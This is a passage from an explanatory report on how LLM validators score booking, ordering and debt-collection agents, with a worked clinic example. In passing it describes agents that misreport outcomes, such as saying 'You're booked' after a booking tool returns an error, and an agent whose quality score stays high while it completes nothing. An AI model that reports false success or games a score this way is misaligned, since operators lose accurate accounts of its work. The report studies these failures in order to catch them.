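The validator was better at ranking agents than one might expect from these figures. Among pairs of agents whose human ratings differed significantly, it matched the human order for all 42 pairs on naturalness and for 84.3% of 51 pairs on coherence. Averaging over many dialogues cancels out some of the errors in individual scores. The 12 agents make 66 pairs, so the coherence test left out 15 whose human ratings did not differ significantly. The validator also placed the agent that people rated most coherent, a GPT-5-mini agent designed by the researchers,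 level with or below others. Average coherence scores can therefore separate a clearly better agent from a clearly worse one, but they are less reliable for choosing among the best agents, and a single conversation's score is less reliable still.

King and Flanigan found no clear relationship between naturalness and the share of problems an agent solved. In one of their examples, a user wants help with an input to a function. The agent asks what types of input the function should accept, and the user replies that it can assume a set, a type of collection in Python. The agent changes the code to assume this and summarizes its work clearly. The exchange reads well, but the fix is wrong because the user wanted the function to raise an error when the input isn't a set. The agent never asked about that case.

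### Quality scores and completed requests

*ToolTurns* measures completion and quality separately on the same conversations. Nine agents each worked through 2,620 problems with a simulated user who made a vague opening request and two follow-ups. To measure completion, the validator judges each request in a separate call, using only that request's messages and tool calls, and returns true or false.

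The validator scores quality with five calls per conversation, covering correctness (30% of the total), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%). Consistency, which concerns whether the agent contradicts its own earlier statements, comes close to part of a coherence score, but the quality score as a whole is not one. The validator agreed with human annotators more closely on completion (kappa 0.68) than on quality (weighted kappa 0.53).

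| Agent | Quality score | Requests completed | All three requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.740 | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.709 | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.693 | 55.2% | 24.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.683 | 60.9% | 29.3% |
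| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% |

The rank correlation between quality and completed requests is 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This figure covers only nine agents, and removing GPT-5.4-mini raises it to about 0.64. Quality is therefore not always a poor guide, but an operator can't know in advance whether the agent under review is the exception. Anyone choosing between GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.8 by quality would have picked GPT-5.4-mini, whose completion rate was 13 percentage points lower.

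The scoring rules help explain this, since an agent that does little has few chances to contradict itself or waste a step. An agent that never calls a tool gets full marks for efficiency, even if it should have called one. It also gets full marks for consistency if it never reuses a fact from a tool. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any agent, 3.6 per conversation. It handled 28.3% of opening requests without looking anything up with a tool, and completed only 44.3% of those.

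In one conversation, a user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's alphabetical list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini replied that it couldn't find Samsung and stopped without completing any of the user's three requests, yet it scored 0.925 for quality. Opus 4.8 completed all three by telling the user that the database was unreliable and describing the phone from its training data. Its quality score was 0.60. In 63 conversations, about 2.4% of its total, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 for quality and completed no requests.

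Completion here means only that the agent did what the user asked. A shop that forbids its agent to describe products from memory would fail Opus's answer. The quality score wouldn't reflect that violation either, because it has no field for the shop's rule.

### Departures from a procedure

In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models notice when an agent leaves its prescribed workflow but keeps producing plausible sentences. One model played an agent and another played the user in 24 tasks, such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. The researchers then reran each conversation and, at one of four points, added an instruction that made the agent switch to a different workflow, skip or repeat steps, pursue another goal, or obey a competing rule such as confirming every detail. The 2,134 original conversations produced 34,144 altered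 ones.

Thirty volunteers judged 428 conversations while able to see the workflow. They first rated how well the agent followed the workflow's steps, from 0 to 100, without knowing whether the conversation was altered. Unaltered conversations averaged 94. Altered conversations averaged 14 when the change came at the earliest point and 58 when it came at the latest. These two averages exclude the competing rules, which keep the workflow's steps in place.

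The volunteers then read an extra instruction and said whether the agent had carried it out. They confirmed 91% of the real instructions and 8% of the decoys that the researchers had attached to unaltered conversations. A validator running on Qwen3.6-35B, which the researchers had selected for its agreement with the volunteers, confirmed 85% of the real instructions in the same sample and 84% across the full dataset.

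So both noticed, but they were given the workflow and, for the confirmation question, a description of what to look for. A coherence validator may have neither. In a test closer to that situation, five models read whole conversations and had to find the turn where the agent first went off course. Giving them the workflow raised the share of altered conversations they flagged from 72–83% to 93–97%, but every model also wrongly flagged more of the unaltered ones (17–82%, up from 10–30%).

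Burdisso and colleagues did not collect coherence ratings, but some of their altered conversations are clearly incoherent. In one of their simplified examples, the agent announces a booking before the user has chosen an apartment. A coherence score would probably catch errors like this. It would be much less likely to catch a missing identity check, because the rest of the conversation looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the check was required.

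### Counting progress twice

An agent that never reaches the booking can lose marks for both completion and coherence, because global coherence includes progress towards the goal. Suppose the clinic averages the two scores, with completion as 0 or 1 and coherence rescaled to 0, 0.5 or 1.

- An agent that repeats itself but moves the appointment scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.
- An agent that never repeats itself but never gets to the appointment scores (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

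The coherence score deducts 0.25 points for repetition and 0.75 for lack of progress, although the clinic meant to give completion and coherence equal weight. Coherence overlaps only partly with completion. For example, an agent that skips the date of birth but moves the appointment loses no coherence points.

The scores can also affect each other if the validator gives them in the same reply. Human raters show a similar halo effect, where a good impression in one respect raises the marks in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 models that graded essays and found an average residual correlation of 0.26 between scores for different traits. On the two essay sets that were most directly comparable with human rating, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Conversations may differ from essays, but there is little reason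 to assume that a validator will score each trait independently without help.

Separate calls are the usual remedy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main runs for this reason. *ToolTurns* also uses a separate call for each of its five quality aspects, and each prompt lists the other four with an instruction not to evaluate them.

Separate calls don't help when two prompts share a criterion. If the coherence prompt also asks whether the agent reached the goal, a failed booking will lower the coherence score. The clinic could report local coherence alone, or reword the global criterion to ask whether the agent took sensible steps toward the goal. An agent that gets a booking error, reports it and offers other times would then keep its full coherence score, even if the patient decides to call back later.

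The clinic can also give each validator call different evidence. The coherence call needs only the messages, while the completion call also needs the instructions, tool calls and tool results, and should cite the turn or result behind its verdict. The original clinic call, which was pleasant but produced no appointment, would then rightly get a 3 for coherence and a fail for completion.

A completion validator should get the full record of a conversation, even when it judges one request or instruction at a time. In one *ToolTurns* conversation, the agent repeated wallet balances that a tool had returned for an earlier request. The validator labeled the balances fabricated because it had only the record of the current request, in which another tool had returned an empty list. The agent hadn't made the balances up, but its answer may still have been wrong, since it never explained why the two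 tools disagreed.

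## The errors validators report and the errors they overlook

When a validator fails a conversation, the operator also needs to know what went wrong. Most errors that validators report fall into eight kinds, shown here with examples from the clinic's booking agent.

| Kind of error | What the agent did | Example | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | Never did something the instructions require | It books a check-up without asking about allergies | Every turn, or the tool log if the step is a tool call |
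| Wrong order | Took a required step too early or too late | It opens the patient's record, then asks for the date of birth | The tool log, lined up with the turns |
| Wrong value | Took the right action with a wrong detail | The patient accepts 10:20 and the agent books 10:50 | The patient's turn and the input to the tool call |
| Unsupported claim | Stated something that no instruction, message or tool result supports | It says "You're booked" after the tool returns an error | The agent's turn and the tool log |
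| Contradiction | Made two statements that can't both be true | It gives the cancellation fee as $40 and later as $50 | Two turns |
| Repeated question | Asked for something the customer had already given | It asks for the date of birth twice | Two turns |
| Early ending | Closed the conversation with work left to do | It says goodbye after the patient accepts a slot, without booking it | The last turns and the tool log |
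| Breach of style or format | Broke a rule about wording or layout | It asks two questions in one turn | One turn |

Breaches of style or format are the only errors a validator can usually judge from the instructions and a single turn. For other kinds, it has to compare turns with each other or with the tool log. Omitted steps are especially difficult to detect because no turn contains the mistake. The validator has to read the whole conversation to establish that a step never happened.

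Breaking the clinic's one-question rule can also lead to a wrong value, though the rule may look like a matter of style. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that must ask a simulated user for help, describes agents that put several questions in one message and then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

The kinds of error also overlap. An agent that says "You're booked" without calling the booking tool has both omitted a step and made an unsupported claim. Two validators can agree about what happened and still report different kinds of error, which matters to an operator who decides what to fix by counting errors of each kind.

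In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether validators can both notice an error and name it. They generated pairs of conversations about the same document and put a single flaw into one turn of one conversation in each pair. Each of 21 models had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and choose the type of flaw from a list of seven, which included contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an early instruction and inventing an answer. A model got credit only if all three choices were correct.

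Weaker models tended to choose "evasion", where the assistant talks around the question. The weakest model chose it 41.6 percentage points too often, and the weakest models chose "unnecessary refusal" about 18 points too rarely. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type. These conversations involved no bookings or other actions, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic. But if most of the errors a validator reports fall in one category, someone should read a few of the conversations before anyone rewrites the agent's instructions.

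### A validator for a coffee-ordering agent

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei compared the ordering agent's validator with human reviewers. The tests used a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, changes the cart, answers questions about products and must get explicit confirmation before placing an order. A program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer turns, from 34 families of scenarios, such as large groups, cancellations and dietary restrictions.

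The validator scored only intent, brand voice and personalization, with optional notes about suspected bugs. A separate release gate decided whether a conversation passed. In the largest batch of the human review, each scenario family had one reviewer, and every finding then went through a second check designed to refute it. The reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. The second check confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22.

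In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the automated system caught two of them, or 22%. With only nine problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a separate batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

The paper credits the two catches to the gate, but the numbering of the conversations suggests that the smaller batch is part of the larger one, in which the gate did not fail any conversations. The two catches may have come from a log of low validator scores. The paper gives three reasons why the system missed so much.

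The validator judged each turn separately, but many of the defects are visible only when a reader compares turns. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the reply, a validator has to check the allergy against the drinks already in the cart. In another, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then says, "ok cool, just confirm my order," referring to the order from three turns back.

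The researchers rate the validator's ability to catch errors as "medium" for a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and as close to none for a lost reference to an earlier order. They give no measured rate for each kind of defect.

**Its rubric had no category for many of the errors.** Across all batches, human review found 30 recurring problems:

| Type of problem | Number | Matching score in the rubric |
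|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart, quantities and what the customer refers to | 8 | None |
| Product knowledge and tool use | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as the confirmation rule | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as resuming after the customer drops a request for a human | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

Half of the problems had no matching score, but the validator still commented on many of them. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with confirmation or the cart, and the validator filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

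**Its release gate did not use the rubric.** All 220 conversations passed, including the 125 with validator notes, because the gate depended only on technical failures and hard-coded checks. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned nothing. Another 144 had both an agent reply and a validator note, and all passed.

The 0 of 23 result is therefore very weak evidence about the model's ability to spot errors, because a perfect validator connected to the same gate would also have caught none. The notes suggest that the model often noticed the defects, even those that spanned several turns. The researchers conclude that the rubric and the gate account for most of the misses.

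However, the paper doesn't report how many of the notes were correct. The researchers sorted them by keyword, which shows what a note was about but not whether the problem was real. Two people independently labeled 80 conversations and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%), while the validator wrote notes on 57% of its 220. The samples may differ, and the two people missed some defects, since seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that only one of them had caught. But the gap is large enough that many of the notes could be false alarms.

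The researchers suggest adding the missing categories and letting a low score or a note fail the conversation, but they have not tested this change. If most of the notes are right, it would improve the validator with little effort. If many are wrong, it would block good conversations, so an operator should have people check a sample of notes first.

The study covers one product and one brand, with whichever validator model the company was using at the time. Its test program was designed to produce many difficult conversations, with cancellations, conflicts and changes of mind. Conversations with ordinary customers would probably contain a larger share of the simple errors that a validator can catch, so the 22% should not be used to estimate what another company's validator misses or to correct its defect rate. An operator can check for the disconnected gate more easily, by submitting a conversation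 with an obvious error and seeing whether the final result changes to a fail.

### Judging each turn or the whole conversation

A validator that scores one reply at a time can still catch a contradiction or a repeated question if its prompt includes the earlier turns. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the validator the conversation so far, the customer's latest message, the database result and the agent's reply. The validator scores the reply from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it fits the conversation, matches the database and follows the policy.

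Scoring each turn also catches errors that are not visible at the end of the conversation. In one example, the database returns no matching restaurant, but the agent tells the user that one exists. Later turns correct this, and the conversation gets full marks on MultiWOZ's Inform and Success rates. In another example, an agent says that a shop has 12 T-shirts when it has 10. The automatic check in τ-bench accepts the answer because the correct number appears elsewhere in the text.

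To test the method, nine people rated 90 conversations with 490 turns. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is more stable when nearly all ratings are alike. The validator's agreement with people was 0.56 on single turns and 0.57 on whole conversations, where the older automatic measures reached 0.41. In a preliminary round, nearly 90% of people's ratings were a 4 or a 5. If ratings in the main test were similarly high, these figures mostly show that the validator recognizes good turns and are weaker evidence that it catches bad ones.

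Averaging the turn scores can hide a serious error. Suppose the agent in the original clinic call takes five turns. The first four match the database and score 5, and the last one, "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:20", scores 1. The average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2, which rounds to "good" on TD-Eval's scale, even though the patient has no appointment. The lowest score is more informative here than the average.

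A validator can miss omitted steps even when it sees the earlier turns. If the clinic's agent has asked for the date of birth but not yet about allergies, it has made no error, because it can still ask. The omission becomes an error only when the agent books the appointment or the conversation ends. A validator that judges only whether each new reply is acceptable can pass every reply and never report the missing question.

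Whole-conversation judging can catch this, but it may give less detail. In TD-Eval, the validator reads two agents' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The results don't always match the turn scores. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 4.39 per turn and GPT-4o 4.20, but GPT-4o ranked higher on whole conversations. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that small differences in turn scores don't show how well an agent reaches the user's goal or recovers from a mistake. But GPT-4o was also the validator, so it may have favored its own conversations. A preference for one conversation also doesn't identify which turn a developer needs to fix.

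For the clinic, turn-level judging suits the rules on wording and the one-question limit. To catch omitted steps, steps in the wrong order and calls that end early, a validator has to read the whole call. Zhang, Wang and Lei also suggest giving the validator a record of what changed at each turn, such as the cart before and after, the order awaiting confirmation and any allergies the customer has mentioned. The validator would then not have to reconstruct the state of the order from the messages, but they have not tested this either.

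### When the simulated user is at fault

A validator can also count a simulated user's mistake as the agent's. Suppose the simulated patient has hidden instructions to accept only a morning appointment, but never mentions this and agrees to Tuesday at 2:00 p.m. The agent books the time the patient accepted, and a final-state check that requires a morning slot marks the agent as failing. The patient might also write "Yes, book that, bye" and end the conversation before the agent can call the booking tool, which makes it look as if the agent forgot to book.

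Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, found many such errors when they tested agents that answer questions about hospital records. A validator read each finished conversation for mistakes by the simulated user, and the system reran any conversation in which it found one. The mistakes that caused reruns break down as follows:

| Mistake by the simulated user | Share of mistakes |
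|---|---|
| Left out a condition that the agent needed | 41.8% |
| Ended the conversation before giving all the information | 19.5% |
| Did something its instructions did not mention | 15.6% |
| Broke a rule on conversation style, such as by revealing all its goals at once | 15.4% |
| Other, such as confirming a wrong value | 7.7% |

The first two rows make up 61.3% of the mistakes, and both kinds of mistake leave the agent without information it needs. The percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often a conversation went wrong.

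*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) reports that 12.0% of trials in its tests of voice agents had to be rerun because of the simulated caller, almost always because the caller had departed from its instructions. Among 714 trials with this kind of mistake, the caller hung up too early in 63.9%, made a choice that its instructions ruled out in 52.9% and left out needed information in 28.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many trials had several mistakes. The early endings occurred even though the instructions explicitly told the caller not to hang up in the same turn as it gave information or approved an action.

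In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people review each of 200 conversations and separated critical mistakes, which make the task impossible, from harmless ones. The simulated user made a mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones, but made a critical mistake in only 13%, 12% and 6%. The researchers attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated user's tools, such as a mock phone, which limit what it can do and report.

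Simulated users have much lower error rates in some newer tests. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports critical mistakes in 4 of 194 conversations, and *AppWorld-UL* found 4 incorrect replies among 312. King and Flanigan added a step that revises the simulated user's messages, and human reviewers then found no fault in 97.5% of dialogues, up from 82.5% without it. The tasks differ, so the figures don't measure progress over time, but they show that a carefully built simulated user can be fairly reliable.

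Even a low rate of simulated-user errors matters when the agent is good. If an agent fails 5 of 100 test conversations and the simulated user's errors caused 2 of those failures, 40% of the reported failures are not the agent's fault. If the agent fails 50, the same 2 conversations account for only 4% of the failures.

Human customers cause failures as well. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. It attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent, compared with 24.5% of those with people. The samples are small, but they suggest that an operator who blames the agent for every failure will often be wrong, whether the customer is simulated or human.

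A simulated user can also make an agent look better than it is. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking test in which the agent said it couldn't find the reservation details. The simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number, flights and price, and the agent carried on as if the booking existed. A validator that accepts the simulated user's messages as fact would count the reservation as confirmed.

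To decide who is at fault, the validator needs the agent's instructions as well as the simulated user's. If the patient never mentions a penicillin allergy, the clinic's agent is at fault, because its second instruction is to ask. If the patient never mentions needing a morning slot, the simulated user is at fault, because the agent was not instructed to ask about times. A real customer has no hidden instructions to check, so the validator can judge only whether the agent acted reasonably on what the customer said.

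Lee and colleagues inspected 100 conversations and found that their validator had wrongly reported errors by the simulated user in 10 and missed minor mistakes in 9. Most of the false reports arose because the validator had access to the correct database query and the simulated user did not. For example, it could report an error when the user asked about "hypertension" in general but the query used specific diagnosis codes. A false report only causes a rerun in their system, but if validator results were used to assign blame, it could attribute the agent's failure to the user.

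### What an error report should contain

An error report should let a developer check each finding without rereading the whole conversation. For the original clinic call, it could look like this, counting only the agent's turns:

| Instruction | Turn | Quoted evidence | Party at fault | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Read the cancellation rule word for word | 4 | "Let us know a day ahead, or there's a small charge." | Agent | Broken |
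| 4. Ask one question per turn | 2 | "Any allergies? And do mornings or afternoons suit you better?" | Agent | Broken |
| 5. Book with the tool and read back the time | 5 | Tool: "Slot no longer available." Agent: "You're booked for Tuesday at 10:20." | Agent | Broken |

The instruction number links each error to an instruction the operator wrote. It also gives every rule its own category, so the validator doesn't have to file a confirmation error under an unrelated category such as brand voice. The validator puts problems with no instruction number on the separate list of things the operator might have wanted.

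A finding is easy to check when it gives the turn and a quotation. Baek and colleagues give an example from a test in which an agent had to email a handbook to a new employee. The validator pointed to step 13, where the email said that the handbook was attached, and noted that the tool call contained no attachment. The validator in the hospital-records study is similarly told to give the exact rule that the simulated user broke and the exact message that broke it. A program can then search the transcript for the quotation and reject any finding whose evidence doesn't appear there. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the validator has misread. An omitted step leaves nothing to quote, so the report should quote the action that came too soon, such as the booking call that the agent made without asking about allergies.

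*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) assigns fault to the user, the agent or the environment, which includes the tools. It classifies the type of failure only when the agent is at fault. In the clinic call, the agent didn't cause the booking error, because the slot was already gone, but it is at fault for telling the patient that the booking had gone through. If it had reported the error and offered other times, the validator's report should have named the environment as the reason there was no appointment.

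The report also needs an "unclear" option for missing evidence, like the "unknown" value described earlier. For example, if the clinic's transcript left out the tool results, the validator couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the fifth instruction. It should mark the finding "unclear" and name the missing result. The program that computes the verdict should then send the call to a person instead of passing it.

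## Telling instruction failures from instructions traded for fluency

In the original clinic call, the agent paraphrased the cancellation rule and asked two questions in one turn. It may have done both to keep the call natural, since receptionists rarely recite rules word for word. If so, it traded the instructions for fluency. A departure from an instruction is a trade only if three things are true:

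- The agent could have followed the instruction.
- The instruction was in force at that point in the conversation.
- The agent departed from it because following it would have made the conversation less natural.

The last condition is a causal claim that the agent would have followed the instruction if doing so hadn't made the conversation less natural. A transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done in that case, so a fail verdict can't establish that the agent traded the instruction for fluency. The validator's written reason can't establish it either, because an explanation such as "the agent prioritized a smooth conversation" is a guess based on the same transcript.

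The right fix depends on why the agent didn't follow the instruction. If it ignored the instruction to sound more fluent, one sentence about priorities may be enough, but that won't help an agent that can't reproduce the rule accurately or has lost track of it.

### Other explanations for the same transcript

The agent may be unable to follow the instruction. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, found failures that look like this in a voice agent for debt collection in Thailand. The agent can only say sentences from a client-approved catalogue, and it calls tools to look up accounts and record outcomes. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter model passed 97–100% of the checks that depended on the conversation, such as whether the details it entered matched what the customer had said. It passed only 67–71% of the checks that depended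 on the written procedure, such as whether it called the required tools and recorded the right outcome.

The customer never hears a tool call, so skipping one does little to improve the flow of the conversation. Training on other procedures raised the lower figures to 93–100%. An untrained model three times the size passed 37 of the 43 test scenarios, while the untrained smaller model passed 15. Both results suggest that the smaller model lacked ability.

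An agent may also follow an instruction at first and lose it as the conversation continues. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks both with every requirement in one message and with the requirements spread over several messages from a simulated user. Spreading them out lowered performance by 39% on average. When the researchers put the reworded requirements back into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The study shows that models can lose track of requirements a user gives over several turns, but it doesn't measure how often they lose an operator's instructions, which are in the system prompt from the start.

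*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test closer to the clinic's situation. The system prompt told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer only in French, and the user then wrote to it in English for eight turns. The French share of its replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% afterwards, and 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout. Two settings that increased the model's attention to the system prompt raised the share of all-French conversations to 84% and 88%, but with only 32 conversations per setting, these gains are not statistically significant. Because it is natural to answer English with English, the drift could come from losing the instruction, trading it for fluency, or some of both.

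Conflicting instructions can produce the same transcript. Suppose the clinic's prompt also says, "Keep replies short and conversational." An agent that paraphrases the cancellation rule has then followed one instruction at the expense of another, and the clinic has to decide which matters more. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) describes a similar conflict in τ-Voice, a test of voice agents. The simulated caller's prompt tells it to say "um" and "uh" in one place and to avoid filler words in another. If the caller rarely says "um", the instruction to say it may be weak, or the contradiction may have cancelled it. The researchers ran the prompt twice to find out which.

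Vague instructions cause similar trouble. The clinic's fourth instruction is unclear about whether "Is Tuesday at 10:20 all right, and shall I book it?" counts as one question or two.

The validator may also report a departure when the agent followed the instruction. For example, it could count "Do mornings or afternoons suit you better?" as two questions because the sentence offers two options.

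### Testing the cause

Before testing these explanations, the clinic should confirm that the agent really departed from its instructions. For the third instruction, a program can search the agent's messages for the exact text of the rule. The fourth is harder to check with a program, because "Any allergies, and do you prefer mornings?" contains two questions but only one question mark, so a person should read a sample of those turns. The clinic can then test the explanations by changing one thing at a time and comparing how often the agent complies.

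One test is to give the agent each instruction alone. For instruction 3, the prompt contains only the cancellation rule and a request to read it to the patient word for word. For instruction 4, it contains the questions about allergies and appointment times, with the limit of one question per turn. An agent that fails this test can't follow the instruction even in easy conditions. Passing shows that it has the basic ability, but it may still fail when it also has to check an identity and book a slot.

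Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, measured how extra tasks affected three models' compliance with formatting rules. Each prompt contained a writing task and a formatting rule, and some also contained other tasks, such as maths problems. A program checked whether the model had followed the rule. Compliance was 86–89% without the extra tasks and 1 to 20 percentage points lower with them.

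Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while all three models continued to avoid forbidden words. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so these figures are rough. The agent also has to remember to read out the cancellation rule later, so a busy call may affect that instruction more than the one-question limit.

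**Compare a priority with a plain reminder.** The clinic adds one of two sentences at the same place in the prompt:

- Reminder: "Read the cancellation rule word for word."
- Priority: "Read the cancellation rule word for word, even if it sounds unnatural."

Both repeat the instruction, but only the second gives exact wording priority over natural flow. If the clinic tested only the second and compliance improved, it wouldn't know whether the agent had needed a new priority or just a reminder. For instruction 4, the equivalent pair is "Ask one question per turn" with and without "even if it sounds unnatural".

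In Mittal's study, a new version of the prompts raised compliance to 90–100%, but any of several changes could have helped. The new prompts put the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", added a reminder at the end and left out the original writing task.

The content of a reminder matters too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models adhered less to an assigned persona as a conversation went on. The median adherence score fell by 21.0 points without intervention and by 6.9 with instructions about specific behaviors. Repeating the whole persona gave results in between. The clinic's two sentences should therefore be equally specific about the rule. If the reminder said only "Follow all your instructions", the priority sentence might do better just because it mentions the cancellation rule.

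To test whether the agent loses an instruction over many turns, the clinic can move the step later by having the simulated patient ask about parking and directions for ten turns before the agent gets to allergies and appointment times. This is better than comparing early and late turns of ordinary calls, because the late turns also contain different questions. In the original call, the agent asked the double question in its second turn, so loss over many turns is unlikely to explain that error.

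**Each version needs many runs**, because the same agent can follow an instruction in one run and break it in the next. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and compared each model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the requirements came over several turns, the gap averaged about 50 percentage points, more than double the gap with a single message. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero still left a gap of about 30 points.

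The clinic can examine a single failed call by rerunning the agent's fourth turn from the same point. If 9 of 20 reruns contain the rule's exact wording, the original failure was partly chance, and there is little point in asking why the agent paraphrased the rule that one time.

**Making the instruction less awkward to follow** is the test that comes closest to the definition of a trade. The priority test can show that the agent put something else ahead of the instruction, but that might be brevity rather than naturalness. The clinic can check which by replacing its formal rule with "If you cancel less than 24 hours ahead, there's a $40 fee," which is about as long but easier to say. Suppose the agent reads the formal version word for word in 40% of calls and the friendlier one in 85%, and manages both almost every time when asked for the step alone. Awkwardness would then be a likely cause,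 because little else has changed.

### What the compliance rates would look like

The following rates are invented. They show the share of 100 test calls in which a program confirmed that the agent read the cancellation rule word for word. In this example, the clinic's prompt includes the line "Keep replies short and conversational."

| Explanation | Original prompt | Step alone | Plain reminder | Exact wording given priority | "Conversational" line removed |
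|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40% | 98% | 44% | 92% | 47% |
| Inability | 40% | 43% | 41% | 45% | 42% |
| Inability during a full call | 40% | 97% | 45% | 48% | 43% |
| Loss of the instruction | 40% | 97% | 90% | 91% | 43% |
| Conflicting instructions | 40% | 98% | 46% | 93% | 91% |

Every row starts at 40%, so results from the original prompt alone can't distinguish the explanations. An agent that is trading exact wording for fluency can read the rule and doesn't need reminding of it, but it changes its behavior when told that exact wording takes priority. The row for conflicting instructions differs mainly in the last column, where removing the "conversational" line solves the problem because that line had asked for the behavior the clinic was complaining about.

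Validator error doesn't need a row because the clinic should find it before the experiment. If the validator passes 40 calls but the program finds that the exact rule was followed in 95, the agent is fine and the validator needs fixing.

With 100 calls per version and rates near 40%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions in the table is about 14 percentage points, so the rise from 40% to 44% could easily be chance. The rise from 44% to 92% is too large for chance to explain.

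A reminder may not fully repair the loss of an instruction, so loss is also harder to rule out than the table suggests. When Laban and colleagues repeated all earlier requirements in every new message, performance improved by 15–20%, but the models still did worse than when they received all the requirements at once. If a plain reminder doesn't help the clinic's agent, the clinic should also check whether the failures become more common in later turns.

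For the one-question limit, suppose the agent asks about allergies and times separately in 95% of calls when the questions come early, but in only 60% when they come after ten turns of other talk. If a reminder just before the late questions brings the rate back to 93%, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction. If the rate is instead about 60% both early and late, and the priority sentence raises it to 94% while a reminder has no effect, the agent was more likely trading the instruction for fluency.

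Real results will often be mixed. Suppose the agent reads the rule exactly in 40% of calls with the original prompt, 65% with a reminder and 90% with the priority sentence. Of every 60 failures under the original prompt, the reminder prevents 25, the priority sentence prevents another 25, and 10 remain. About 25 could be trades, but the clinic couldn't tell which ones, because the experiment only compares rates across many calls.

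### Whether a departure is acceptable

Knowing why an agent departed from an instruction isn't enough to tell whether the departure matters. An agent might replace "Welcome to the clinic" with "Hi, you've reached the clinic" to sound friendlier, and nobody would mind. But if it loses track of an instruction and accidentally leaves out a legally required notice, the clinic may have broken the law.

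Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues explain that Thai law requires a debt collector to give the debtor the collector's name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. If someone else answers, the collector may ask only how to contact the debtor and may not disclose the debt. The agent therefore has to confirm who it is speaking to before it mentions the debt, even if that sounds abrupt, and it breaks the rules if it gives the right information in the wrong order.

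Even here, wording can vary, because the catalogue can hold several approved phrasings for the same step and the test accepts any of them. The client approves these in advance, so the agent never has to decide how much of a disclosure it can safely reword. The clinic could likewise approve both a formal and a conversational version of its cancellation rule, which would remove much of the reason to paraphrase.

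A call can follow a procedure perfectly and still be illegal, since the procedure may be wrong. In one representative procedure, a program could check only 8 of the 35 constraints. The researchers also audited their specifications and tests and found 11 defects, 3 of which their scoring could not detect. One defect that the scoring did reveal had caused the balance to be illegally disclosed to an unverified caller in about 1% of the generated training conversations.

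For most instructions, the operator can choose how closely the agent's words must match. The choice changes the verdict on the clinic's cancellation rule:

| Standard | Suitable for | "Let us know a day ahead, or there's a small charge." | "If you cancel less than 24 hours ahead, there's a $40 fee." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | A legally required notice | Fail | Fail |
| Same facts | A price or a deadline | Fail | Pass |
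| Same purpose | A greeting or a general warning | Pass | Pass |

The first paraphrase, which is close to what the agent said in the original call, leaves out the amount. A patient who later has to pay $40 could fairly complain, so the paraphrase is poor even for a clinic that doesn't require exact words.

### Strict or flexible adherence

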